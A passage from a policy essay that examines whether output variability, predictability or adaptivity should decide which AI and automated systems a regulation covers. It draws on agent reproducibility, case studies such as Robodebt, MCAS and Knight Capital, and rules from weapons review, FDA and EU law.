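The point about rare harmful answers holds without those numbers, but it concerns how to test a model and doesn't settle how a company should run one. Joshi and colleagues accept deterministic modes for debugging and for checking that an update has not broken anything. They also tend to equate deterministic running with greedy decoding, but batch-invariant routines make the arithmetic repeatable at any temperature. A tester could therefore draw 3,000 samples, each with its own recorded seed, find the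 dangerous answer, and reproduce it exactly for the developer.

Their distinction between three kinds of stability is more useful for a regulator. Outputs can be identical bit for bit, occur with stable frequencies, or keep the same meaning in different words. A test of output nondeterminism treats a change in wording the same as a change in meaning. But a tenant who asks the housing office's chatbot about a repair on two different days probably doesn't mind different wording, but does mind if one reply promises a visit and the other refuses it.

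### Agents over many steps

An agent adds further sources of variation because it acts on what it reads and then reads the results. Hydari and Iqbal sort these sources by where they enter. The text the model receives may differ because the agent has stored new memories or retrieved other documents. The software that interprets the model's output may time out and try again. The tools may return something new because databases, web pages and clocks change. Fixing the seed removes none of this variation. Even if the company runs its purchasing agent at temperature 0 with batch-invariant routines, the agent might order paper from one shop on Monday and from another on Tuesday because the first has raised its price.

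The agent also changes its own surroundings. If it bought the last box of toner on the first run, it can't buy that box on a second run with the same instruction. To repeat a run exactly, the company would have to replace the live shops with recorded responses, as Hydari and Iqbal recommend for tests of reproducibility.

Small differences matter more in an agent than in a chatbot, because a few tokens can determine which tool the agent uses. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-service agent that either looks up an order or escalates the case to a human. Once two runs take different actions, they get different results to use in the next step.

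Small chances of divergence at each step add up quickly. Suppose two runs that have matched so far have a 95% chance of taking the same action at the next step. The chance that they match for 20 steps is then 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. It rises to about 82% if the chance per step is 99%, and to about 98% if it is 99.9%. The Feynman answers diverged in a similar way. Only eight of the 1,000 answers differed from the rest at token 103, but by token 1,000 the most common version made up less than 8% of them.

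The calculation concerns identical paths, but different paths may produce the same result. In one run, the system may buy the paper before the toner, and in another, the toner before the paper. If the company ends up with the same supplies at the same price, it loses nothing from the difference.

### What counts as the same input

A test of whether the same input can produce different outputs needs a rule for when two inputs are the same. For their own purposes, Joshi and colleagues don't count the hardware or the other requests in the batch as part of the input, because each user expects the same answer to the same prompt. A statute would also have to specify whether these count. The table shows whether a single decision by the purchasing agent could vary, depending on what the rule holds fixed and how the company runs the agent. It assumes that the hardware and software stay the same and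 that shop prices change.

| What the rule holds fixed | Sampling on, ordinary server | Sampling on, batch-invariant server | Temperature 0, ordinary server | Temperature 0, batch-invariant server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's instruction | Can vary | Can vary | Can vary | Can vary |
| Also memory and tool results | Can vary | Can vary | Can vary | Fixed |
| Also the seed | Can vary | Fixed | Can vary | Fixed |
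| Also the other requests in the batch | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |

If only the user's instruction counts as input, the rule covers the agent however the company runs it, but it also covers a navigation app that uses live traffic data and a web page that shows the weather. If everything counts, as in ISO/IEC's definition, the rule covers almost no software, because nearly every program is deterministic once its complete state is fixed. The only remaining sources of variation would be hardware faults, true randomness and the few operations that depend on which processor core finishes first.

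The middle rows avoid both extremes, but they make a system's legal status depend on odd facts, such as how its server batches requests. Suppose two companies run the same agent at temperature 0, with the same ability to spend money, under a rule that holds memory and tool results fixed. One company rents space on a busy shared server, where the batch size changes all the time, so its agent counts as autonomous. The other has its own machine that handles one request at a time, so the batch size never changes and its agent counts as automated.

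### Changing a system's status with a setting

A firm can escape such a rule cheaply by setting the temperature to 0, fixing the seed, or paying for deterministic serving. It can also store the first answer to each question and return it whenever the question is repeated, which requires no change to the model. In every case the agent keeps its model, tools and access to the account. For a small deployment, the slower deterministic software would probably cost far less than the compliance costs that Yew and colleagues cite.

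The rule can also cover a system by accident. If the benefits agency adds a randomly chosen greeting to its debt notices, the same records will produce different outputs, and the program will count as autonomous on a literal reading of the rule. The agency could take the program out of scope again by deleting the greeting.

A test based on whether a system is capable of nondeterministic output would stop the simplest evasion, which is turning sampling off, but it would cover far too much. Many ordinary classifiers, such as spam filters, calculate a probability before they give an answer, and an engineer could make any of them sample from it with a line or two of code. If regulators instead judged a system in the configuration the provider supplies, the provider would determine the product's legal status by choosing its default settings.

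Developers can no longer adjust the sampling settings on some recent models. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, written for developers who use the model through OpenRouter, warns that temperature and two related settings are "no longer supported and will be ignored", and its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* gives the same warning for Claude Opus 4.7. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message saying that a GPT-5 model accepts only the default temperature of 1. Another thread there, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, contains a table of OpenAI's models with a note that reasoning models generally allow no sampling settings.

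A company that builds an agent on one of these models can't switch sampling off itself. The model's provider still can, and doing so could change the status of thousands of customers' products under the rule at once. Companies that run openly available models on their own machines keep full control over sampling. Removing the setting therefore reduces the number of firms that could evade the rule this way, but the most powerful ones still could.

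### What an outside tester can establish

Two different answers to the same question prove that the output can vary, at least if only the question counts as input. It is much harder to prove that the output can't vary. Even after 20 identical answers, the system could still be answering differently up to 14% of the time, at the usual 95% confidence level. An inspector who had asked about Feynman 20 times and compared the answers up to the 103rd token would have had only about a 15% chance of seeing "New York City" at all.

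A system may also give identical answers because it stores earlier ones and reuses them. Pinhanez and colleagues tested only open models, mainly on their own machines, because they worried that undisclosed caches in commercial services could cause errors in research. A regulated firm could easily use such a cache to pass a test of determinism.

The tester also can't tell where a difference came from. When a bank's system both approves and refuses the same loan application, the bank may have sampling turned on, or the server may have been busier the second time and so resolved a near-tie differently. The bank may also have updated the model overnight. Testers used to be able to rule out sampling by setting the temperature to 0, but many current models don't allow that. The applicant has reason to complain in any of these cases, but they call for different remedies, and a rule based only on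 whether outputs vary would not distinguish them.

An inspector needs the company's internal records to find out why outputs vary. Hydari and Iqbal would have operators log the full text the model received, its output, the action the software took in response, and what each tool returned. An engineer with those records, the seed, and the same hardware and software can replay a decision and change one factor at a time. Hatta would go further and make reproducibility a condition for using the most advanced systems in government procurement, defence and safety-critical medicine. Independent bodies would rerun the models and publish digital fingerprints of the results.

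Hatta admits that such duties could favour large companies, which can afford the infrastructure, and wants to scale them to the size and field of the model. A company would comply by making its agent reproducible, which would let the regulator replay the agent's decisions. Under a scope test based on variable output, the same change would put the company outside the regulator's reach.

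## Whether deterministic systems are more predictable or less harmful

Some deterministic processes are impossible to predict in practice, and some of the worst recent software failures came from programs that followed fixed rules. Both facts count against a test based on variable output, which would exempt reproducible systems from regulation. That exemption would matter little if those systems were predictable or seldom hurt anyone. The test needs at least one of these to be true, because variation itself is harmless when it changes only a greeting or a choice of words.

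### Fixed rules with unpredictable results

One deterministic rule replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x) and repeats. Starting from 0.3, the first step gives 4 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.84. Starting from 0.3001, it gives about 0.8402, and the two sequences stay close for a while.

| Step | Starting from 0.3 | Starting from 0.3001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3000 | 0.3001 |
| 4 | 0.0225 | 0.0220 |
| 8 | 0.4476 | 0.4755 |
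| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.0096 |
| 12 | 0.5542 | 0.1465 |
| 14 | 0.0464 | 1.0000 |

By step 14 they are at almost opposite ends of the range, although the rule involves no chance. Mathematicians call this deterministic chaos. The gap doubles at each step on average, so measuring the starting value ten times more precisely adds only three or four steps of useful prediction. Rounding errors grow in the same way, so the results from a computer that keeps about 16 significant digits bear no relation to the true sequence after some 50 steps.

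Determinism doesn't guarantee predictability, because in some deterministic systems a small difference in input can grow into a large difference in output. In most software, small errors stay small. If a clerk enters slightly too many hours in a payroll program, the pay comes out slightly too high. The concern is with systems whose output affects their next input, such as a drone that steers by what it sees, because each move changes its view.

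A trained neural network can be fragile even without this kind of feedback. Suppose a simple classifier receives a picture of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies each brightness by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and reports a stop sign if the total is above zero. One photograph of a stop sign scores 0.6, so the classifier labels it correctly. Someone then changes every pixel by 0.01, too little for most people to notice, darkening those with positive weights and brightening those with negative ones. Each change lowers the total by only 0.0001, but 10,000 of them lower it by 1. The new total is −0.4, so the classifier no longer reports a stop sign.

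If the pixels changed by the same amount in random directions, the effects would mostly cancel out, and the total would typically move by about 0.01. A tester who tried random variations of the photograph would therefore almost certainly miss the failure, even though it recurs every time the system is given that altered picture. Real networks are much more complicated, but they consist largely of sums like this one, so small changes can add up in the same way.

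### Random draws with predictable totals

The tax agency's audit lottery has the opposite combination of properties. Suppose the pool contains a million returns and the program gives each one a 1% chance of selection, independently of the others. Nobody can predict which returns it will pick. But the agency can expect about 10,000 audits, and in 95 years out of 100 the total will fall between roughly 9,800 and 10,200, so managers know how many auditors to hire. The forecast is less useful for small groups, such as a village with 500 returns, where the expected number is five but anything from one to ten would be unremarkable.

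The agency uses chance on purpose, because if it audited everyone who claimed more than $5,000 in expenses, people would soon learn to claim $4,900. A deterministic program could be easier to cheat.

Chaotic rules can also have stable rates. From almost any starting point, about a fifth of the values that 4x(1 − x) produces in the long run are below 0.1, though nobody can tell which ones without doing the calculation. Knowing the rate is enough when someone can correct individual mistakes afterwards. For example, an honest taxpayer who gets audited loses a few days. A commander may likewise know that a drone misidentifies one vehicle in a hundred, but can't undo a strike on the wrong vehicle.

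### What a clean test record proves

If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest failure rate compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence. For large n, that rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 passes and no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million passes with no failures.

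The trials have to be independent, and repeated runs of a deterministic system on one input are not. If the system passes once, it will pass the other 299 times unless the hardware fails, so the result covers only that exact input. To put a 1% limit on the failure rate in use, the tester needs 300 inputs drawn at random from the situations the system will meet. A stochastic system also needs 300, with one run of each, so determinism doesn't reduce the number of situations to test, although it makes repeating any one of them unnecessary.

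Determinism helps testers most when there are few possible inputs. The controller of a small lift might face 2,000 combinations of buttons, doors and floors, and a tester can try each one once. If the controller were stochastic, each combination would need about 3,000 runs to rule out a failure rate above one in a thousand. But the number of inputs soon becomes too large to test exhaustively. A picture made of 10 × 10 black or white squares has 2^100 possible versions, and a machine that checked a billion every second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all.

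*AI, Robots, and Swarms* (Ilachinski, 2017), a study for the US defence research organisation CNA, gives four reasons why autonomous systems are hard to test. They have too many possible states to search, and their behaviour depends on surroundings too varied to reproduce. Complex adaptive systems can do new things in situations nobody tried, and existing tests use scripted environments that reveal little about whether operators should trust the machine. Ilachinski calls AI "fundamentally unpredictable", but none of the four difficulties requires the machine to use chance. The military drone with its deterministic planner would have at least the first two.

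The 3/n limit also assumes that the test situations resemble the real ones. Geopolitical Hub's *Black Box paradox* describes military AI that behaves predictably in simulation but produces unexpected results in the field, where conditions change and opponents try to deceive it. An enemy who disguises trucks is looking for inputs that make the system fail, so a failure rate measured on randomly chosen trucks may be far too low.

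### What determinism is good for

Determinism is useful in practice mostly after something has gone wrong. Investigators can replay the failure, then rerun the same recorded data after a repair to check whether the failure is gone. If a stochastic system has no recorded seed, a rerun without the failure might mean that the repair worked or that the failure didn't occur this time by chance.

Determinism also helps auditors. To check a bank's system for discrimination, an auditor can submit the same loan application twice, changing only the applicant's sex. If the system is deterministic and its stored data hasn't changed, any difference in the answer must come from the change of sex. If the system draws at random, the auditor needs many such pairs to separate discrimination from chance. Someone billed under a fixed formula can also ask an adviser to recalculate the bill, if the agency discloses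 the formula.

None of this prevents the first failure, and it limits later ones only if somebody looks at the records and acts on them.

### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system that became known as Robodebt to reclaim welfare payments. The system used income averaging, which the Federal Court of Australia described in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). It spread a person's income from tax records evenly over the fortnights in the period under review and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight.

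Averaging works for people with steady wages. But suppose a casual worker earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The tax office records A$13,000 for the year. Averaged over 26 fortnights, this is A$500 each, so the worker seems to have concealed A$500 a fortnight while on benefits. If the agency had tested the program on 300 people with steady wages, it might well have found no errors.

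Recipients then had to explain the discrepancy, and those who did not provide enough information were given a debt, which the government could take from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts. It unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the judgment that approved a second settlement with A$475 million in compensation, Beach (2026) called the scheme "a fiasco in public administration". The judge noted that the government had continued it despite many tribunal decisions against income averaging and legal advice that the practice was unlawful, and he referred to many documented deaths connected with the debts. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total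 cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

Determinism played some part in Robodebt's unlawful debts. A royal commission found the automation "extremely rigid", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, because the program could not depart from its coded rules until a person changed them. The rule therefore made the same kind of error about everyone with irregular earnings, and errors in the same direction do not cancel out. But the fault lay in the rule, because a clerk applying the same formula by hand would have produced the same unlawful debts more slowly, and a random element would not have made them lawful.

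The lack of review seems to have mattered more. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the commission's finding that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) records that outside checks, including the ombudsman, the information commissioner's office and the appeals tribunal, did not hinder the scheme. It also records dishonesty and collusion to hide the lack of a legal basis, which no technical test could have detected.

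The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear path to review and an explanation in plain language. It also recommended that agencies make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts, and that the government consider establishing a body to audit such systems. These protections are useful whether or not a program's output varies, and a statute that reserved them for systems with variable output would have excluded the victims of Robodebt.

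### MCAS

The Boeing 737 MAX had flight-control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) explains that MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote the report after an 18-month investigation.

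On 29 October 2018, the sensor gave false readings on Lion Air flight 610. MCAS forced the nose down more than 20 times as the pilots struggled against it, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. On 10 March 2019, false readings triggered MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Nothing in the committee's account suggests that the software used chance. Its consistency made matters worse in one respect, because it kept responding to the same false signal however often the pilots raised the nose. But Boeing could have avoided this with equally deterministic software that compared both sensors and stopped intervening when they disagreed.

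Each aircraft also had two trained pilots supervising it. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser with two switches. They landed safely, but the captain did not record the use of the switches in the maintenance log, so the next crew lacked information that might have saved them. Courthouse News reports that the committee found Boeing had withheld test data in which pilots took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to an MCAS activation, while federal guidelines assumed they would take four.

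The committee blamed faulty technical assumptions, a lack of openness by Boeing's management, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had reviewed and certified the aircraft. The harm was so large partly because other aircraft of the same model had the same design flaw. Airlines were still flying the 737 MAX five months after the first crash, despite whatever investigators had learned from it.

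### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million through an error that lasted about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the failure back almost a decade. Knight had a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In 2003 the firm stopped using one of the program's functions, Power Peg, but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

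In July 2012, Knight installed new code on seven of the program's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker attached to an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. When orders with this flag reached the eighth server, Power Peg started running. Without its counter, it kept sending orders to the market after the customer's request had been filled. The system turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Staff then made things worse by removing the new code from the other seven servers, which started Power Peg on those too.

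Each server followed fixed rules, but if someone had sent the same order twice that morning, one server could have handled it correctly and another could have multiplied it thousands of times. The program's output was therefore nondeterministic, but only because of an installation error. An inspector who had tested it a month earlier would presumably have found no such variation and classified it as automated.

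The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the disaster. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error, but nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw the unwanted positions building up, but their monitoring tool could not stop the orders automatically. An automatic limit might have helped more than another person watching a screen.

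Speed mattered more here than in the other two cases. The SEC observed that speed can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". Knight paid a $12 million penalty to the SEC without admitting or denying the findings. The main rule it had broken requires brokers with direct access to the markets to control the risks of that access. That duty applies whether or not their software is deterministic or counts as AI.

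### Whether other laws already cover such cases

These three disasters show that a scope test based on variable output can miss systems capable of very serious harm. They can't show that deterministic software is as dangerous as stochastic software. They are well known because they were so bad, and a fair comparison would require knowing how many systems of each kind are in use and how often they fail.

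A supporter of the test could answer that aviation, securities and social security law already covered all three cases, so a new AI law did not need to. This is reasonable for aircraft and stockbrokers, which have specialised regulators with the power to demand better controls. It is less convincing for Robodebt, because the government claimed debts based on income averaging alone for more than four years although the law did not permit them. People needed better ways to discover and challenge what the program was doing, which a general law on automated decisions could provide.

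### From variation to unpredictability

Supporters also reply that they never meant literal variation between runs. NATO's definition, after all, refers to a "potentially unpredictable" course of action. On this view, the test is whether the user can foresee what the system will do, and users may be unable to do so even when the system is deterministic.

This version fits the three disasters much better. The casual worker had no reason to expect a debt, the Lion Air pilots did not know what was forcing the nose down, and nobody at Knight expected Power Peg to start. But predictability depends on who is predicting. The Federal Court of Australia thought it "should have been obvious" to ministers and senior officials that income averaging would give wrong results for people with irregular earnings. An engineer who knew that MCAS relied on one sensor could have worked out what a false reading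 might do. Robodebt and MCAS probably count as predictable if the legal test is what the designer could foresee. They don't if the test is what the people exposed to the system could foresee, but almost no program whose workings are secret would count as predictable under that test.

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) examined the question for weapons in *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), Arthur Holland Michel's study of predictability and understandability throughout the life of a military AI system. UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines*, which introduces the study, acknowledges that the debate had not made clear what role either should play in compliance with existing law or proposed new rules, or how anyone could measure or enforce the appropriate thresholds.

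A regulator could measure predictability with a forecasting trial. It could give 20 trained operators the supplier's manual and descriptions of 100 situations, ask them to write down what the drone will do in each, and then run the drone. Suppose the operators are right 90% of the time. Engineers who built the drone might do better and new recruits worse. The score also depends on how detailed the forecasts have to be. "It will attack a vehicle" is much easier to get right than "it will attack the second truck from the north". If the regulator chooses only situations in open desert, the result is weak evidence of how predictable the drone is in cities.

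A high score can also be misleading. If a spam filter lets 90% of messages through, someone who always predicts "let through" will be right 90% of the time without knowing anything about the filter. Someone who gives every tax return a 1% chance of audit is perfectly accurate about the lottery as a whole, but can't name one return that will be picked. The law would have to specify whether such a probability forecast counts as predicting the lottery.

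Ilachinski's example of surprise comes from the board game Go. In the second game of a 2016 match, an AI program played a move so unexpected that its opponent, the champion Lee Sedol, left the room for 15 minutes. Spectators who could not have guessed that move might still have guessed who would win, which is what counts in a board game. Similarly, a company may care less about which shop its purchasing agent chooses than about whether the agent stays within budget. The company might be unable to predict the agent's individual steps but still able to predict that it will stay within budget.

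In negligence cases, courts consider what a reasonable person would have foreseen, not what the particular defendant did foresee. A statute could similarly define predictability by how well a trained operator can forecast a system's behavior, given the supplier's documentation and the conditions for which the system was sold. Regulators could then measure predictability, at least roughly. This measure would also be harder to game than a test based on output variability. A firm can fix a random seed without making its customers any safer, but to get a better forecasting score it would have to explain its product more clearly or restrict where it operates.

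Such a trial is better for deciding whether someone may use a system, or how strict the duties should be, than for deciding whether the law applies. It costs money, and a firm would not know whether it had any duties until the trial ended. A harmful rule would also count as predictable once people understood it. If the Australian government had published the averaging formula with a worked example, a recipient could have calculated the false debt in advance but would still have been billed for it.

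## The case for adaptivity

A test result describes a system as it was when it was tested. If the system keeps learning afterwards, people may rely on a result that no longer applies. This is the main argument for making adaptivity the legal criterion, which would single out systems that change their own behaviour after approval.

Suppose a warehouse robot stops whenever a person comes within one metre, and an inspector approves it at that distance. Each time the robot stops for someone who turns out not to have been in its path, it cuts the distance by 1%. After 100 such stops, the distance is 0.99^100 metres, or about 37 centimetres. Nobody has noticed any single change, and the certificate still refers to one metre.

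This robot is deterministic, so two robots with the same history would stop at the same distance. The tax agency's audit lottery produces different results every year, but the agency still runs the rule it approved. An inspector can estimate the lottery's error rate from many runs and keep using that estimate, whereas the robot's error rate keeps changing.

An inspector could instead approve the way the robot learns. If the maker sets a minimum distance of 80 centimetres, the inspector can test the robot at that distance too. This is much harder with a neural network, because nobody can list all the versions that further training might produce.

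### Legal reviews of new weapons

The argument has its clearest legal application in Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) reports that more than 170 states are parties to the treaty, but cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct such reviews. The US has not joined the treaty but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

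A committee, a single official or even a commander in the field can carry out the review, which is usually secret. The campaign group Article 36 (2016), which takes its name from the provision, notes that no international mechanism oversees compliance.

The ICRC explains that the review concerns a weapon's normal or expected use, so the reviewer does not have to foresee every misuse. The reviewer can also attach conditions to the weapon's use. In one of Buchan's examples, an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewer can tell commanders in which of these conditions to use it.

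Such conditions depend on test results. If the vehicle keeps adjusting its software on patrol, its accuracy may no longer match those results. According to a 2017 UNIDIR report quoted by Taddeo and Blanchard, a system that learns in the field is "not the same system it was when deployed". The ICRC (2026) gives weapons that change through machine learning after activation as an example of systems whose output users may be unable to predict or explain.

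Buchan disagrees with those who want states to review such weapons continuously. Article 36 applies to "new" weapons, and in his view an existing weapon becomes new only when it changes materially. If engineers make a drone lighter to save fuel, it needs no new review, but software that defends a state's own networks needs one if they modify it to pursue the enemy on the enemy's networks. Australia's defence department, by contrast, plans to extend reviews of autonomous weapons throughout their life, including while they are in service.

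Buchan's rule suits changes that engineers make, because they know what they have changed. When a weapon changes itself, somebody has to keep measuring it to tell whether the change is material. They also have to compare it with the version that the reviewer approved. Each 1% cut in the warehouse robot's stopping distance is trivial on its own, but the total drop from one metre to 37 centimetres is not. So even Buchan's rule seems to need continuous monitoring, though not continuous legal review.

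### Learning in official definitions

Taddeo and Blanchard compared twelve official definitions of autonomous weapons and found that only those of France and China stress learning. France thought such weapons would probably need it to cope with complex battlefields. Taddeo and Blanchard call the omission of learning problematic even in the US and ICRC definitions, which they consider the most comprehensive. They argue that learning makes weapons less predictable and harder to control, and makes it harder to assign responsibility for their actions.

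The proposed definition distinguishes a system's internal states from its transition rules, which determine how it moves from one state to the next. A patrol robot that switches from "patrolling" to "recharging" when its battery falls to 20% changes its state under a fixed rule. If it learns that 20% is too little on cold nights and starts returning at 30%, it has changed the rule.

Under their definition, an autonomous weapon must be able, without another agent's direct intervention, to change its own states to achieve a goal in a changing environment and to identify, select or attack targets. It "may also" be able to change its transition rules. A weapon that never learns can therefore be autonomous. Their example is a sensor that detects an incoming object and triggers fire to destroy it.

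Taddeo and Blanchard argue that definitions should mention learning, yet they make it optional. This is consistent, since they want to draw attention to a feature that more and more weapons have. But an optional element can't decide whether a particular weapon falls under a rule, so a court could ignore the clause about transition rules without changing the outcome of any case.

The distinction between a change of state and a change of rule is also harder to apply to a neural network. Taddeo and Blanchard count a network's weights, the numerical settings that training adjusts, as part of its internal state. But the weights also determine how the network responds to its next input. A weight update could therefore count as either kind of change, and a statute would have to specify which.

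China does make learning a requirement. In 2018 it listed five characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons:

- a lethal payload
- no human intervention or control during the entire task
- no way to stop the weapon once it has started
- killing regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets
- "evolution", in which the weapon learns from its environment and expands its capabilities beyond human expectations

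An earlier definition, used by the Chinese military in 2011, covered weapons that use AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically, but it did not mention learning.

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) suggests that a treaty could ban "unacceptable" weapons, which it identifies as those with all five characteristics. China also asks for more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution.

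Gerald Mako's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (Lieber Institute, 2026) criticises this threshold as remarkably narrow and finds that China kept it unchanged through the 2025 talks. The criticism seems right, because a weapon that nobody could stop and that killed indiscriminately would fall outside the ban if its software never learned. Existing law already prohibits indiscriminate weapons, but a new ban that left them to that law would add little.

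The five characteristics remain a proposal, since the review conference of November 2026 did not authorise treaty negotiations.

### Locked algorithms in US medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical software, has more practical experience with adaptivity. Its 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, defines a "locked" algorithm in a footnote as one that gives the same result each time it receives the same input and "does not change with use". The main text mentions only the first property. An algorithm can have either property without the other.

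| | Same result for the same input | Different results for the same input |
|---|---|---|
| Does not change with use | A fixed table of drug doses | A chatbot with a frozen model and sampling on |
| Changes with use | A scan reader that retrains itself every month, as long as both tests fall between updates | A chatbot that retrains itself and has sampling on |

The frozen chatbot does not fit the FDA's scheme. It is not locked, because its answers vary, and it is not adaptive, because the FDA describes an adaptive algorithm as one that changes its behaviour through a defined learning process. The scan reader, by contrast, appears to be locked to an inspector who submits the same scan twice in one afternoon, because it gives the same answer both times.

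For an approval system, whether a product changes with use matters more than whether its outputs are repeatable. Under the existing rules, a manufacturer that significantly changed its algorithm would probably have to apply to the FDA again, so a device that kept learning might need repeated applications.

The FDA's solution was to approve changes in advance. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains that a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application, listing the updates it intends to make and how it will carry out the training and testing. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new submission, but it must follow the plan exactly. Any other change that would normally need review still does. For example, the maker of software that detects breast lesions could plan to retrain it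 on new mammograms, provided that each version finds at least as many cancers as the approved one.

The first predetermined change control plans appeared as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), several years before Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for them. The FDA published final guidance in December 2024, and the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025.

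Whether the FDA regulates a program depends on whether the program has a medical purpose, not on whether it adapts. The 2019 paper bases risk on how serious the patient's condition is and how important the software's information is to the medical decision. Software that diagnoses a critical illness falls into the highest risk category whether or not it learns. Adaptivity affects only how the manufacturer must handle later changes.

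In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI and accepted comments until 19 October. The paper is too preliminary to count as draft guidance. Covington reports that it grades risk by the consequences of an incorrect output and by what the software does, from providing information to acting autonomously. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI* adds that monitoring of non-deterministic devices may have to include the foundation model, the general-purpose model on which a manufacturer builds its product.

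### Machinery, product liability and the UK white paper

The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, applies from 20 January 2027. It has special rules for safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. An independent body must assess these components, so the manufacturer can't certify them alone. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover intended changes in behaviour after sale that are foreseeable. The maker of the warehouse robot would have to consider how far the stopping distance could shrink.

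The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". On a narrow reading, it covers only components that keep learning in use. On a broad reading, it also covers a camera system that learned to recognise people during development and stopped learning before sale, because its behaviour came from training and not from a programmer. The ordinary meaning of the words favours the narrow reading. But a network that no longer learns can be just as hard to inspect, which is a reason to have it independently assessed too. A manufacturer cannot tell whether it may certify its own product until it knows which reading is correct.

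The EU's new Product Liability Directive uses adaptivity differently. It covers products, including software, that go on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. When a court decides whether a product is defective, it must consider, among other things, the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale. Manufacturers can often defend themselves by showing that a defect probably did not exist when they sold the product, but not if the defect comes from software or updates within their control. Proof that the robot stopped at one metre on the day of sale would therefore be of little help to its maker. A product that never learns can be defective too, so adaptivity is not a scope test here either.

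In March 2023 the UK government published a white paper, *A Pro-Innovation Approach to AI Regulation*, that described AI by two characteristics, adaptivity and autonomy. It called systems autonomous if they could make decisions without a human's express intent or continuing control. Its definition of adaptivity was much broader than change after approval. It included systems that developers train only once and that then draw inferences nobody programmed, so a frozen language model counts as adaptive. The white paper was not a statute, and it left existing regulators to apply its principles in their own fields. The government listed the two characteristics separately, which implied that learning is not what makes a system autonomous.

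### Four ways in which a system can change

These rules are easiest to apply to a system that updates its own weights, but AI products can also change in other ways. The company's purchasing agent might save notes about past orders. In the earlier example, it had a 73.1% chance of buying without asking first. Suppose it saves a note that its manager dislikes being interrupted, and reading this note raises the model's score for "buy" from 2 to 4. The chance of buying without asking then rises to 95.3%, although the model's weights have not changed.

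A model can also learn within a conversation. If an employee shows it three invoices with the correct budget codes, it may code the fourth correctly but lose this ability when the conversation ends. Finally, the provider can replace the model with a new version overnight, perhaps without telling the company.

The table applies the wording of four rules to these changes, though courts and regulators might interpret some of the rules differently. It leaves out the UK white paper because that paper classifies all of these systems as adaptive from the start.

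| Change | Article 36, as Buchan reads it | FDA: "does not change with use" | Machinery Regulation: "self-evolving" | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system updates its own weights | New review if the change is material | Not locked | Covered if it has a safety function | Relevant to whether the product is defective |
| The system saves and reuses memories | New review if the change is material | Probably not locked | Unclear | Probably relevant |
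| The model learns within a conversation | Probably no new review | Probably still unchanged | Probably not covered | Unclear |
| The provider releases a new version | New review if the change is material | Not a change with use, but may need FDA review | Not self-evolving, but other rules on modifications may apply | Maker liable for defects from updates it controls |

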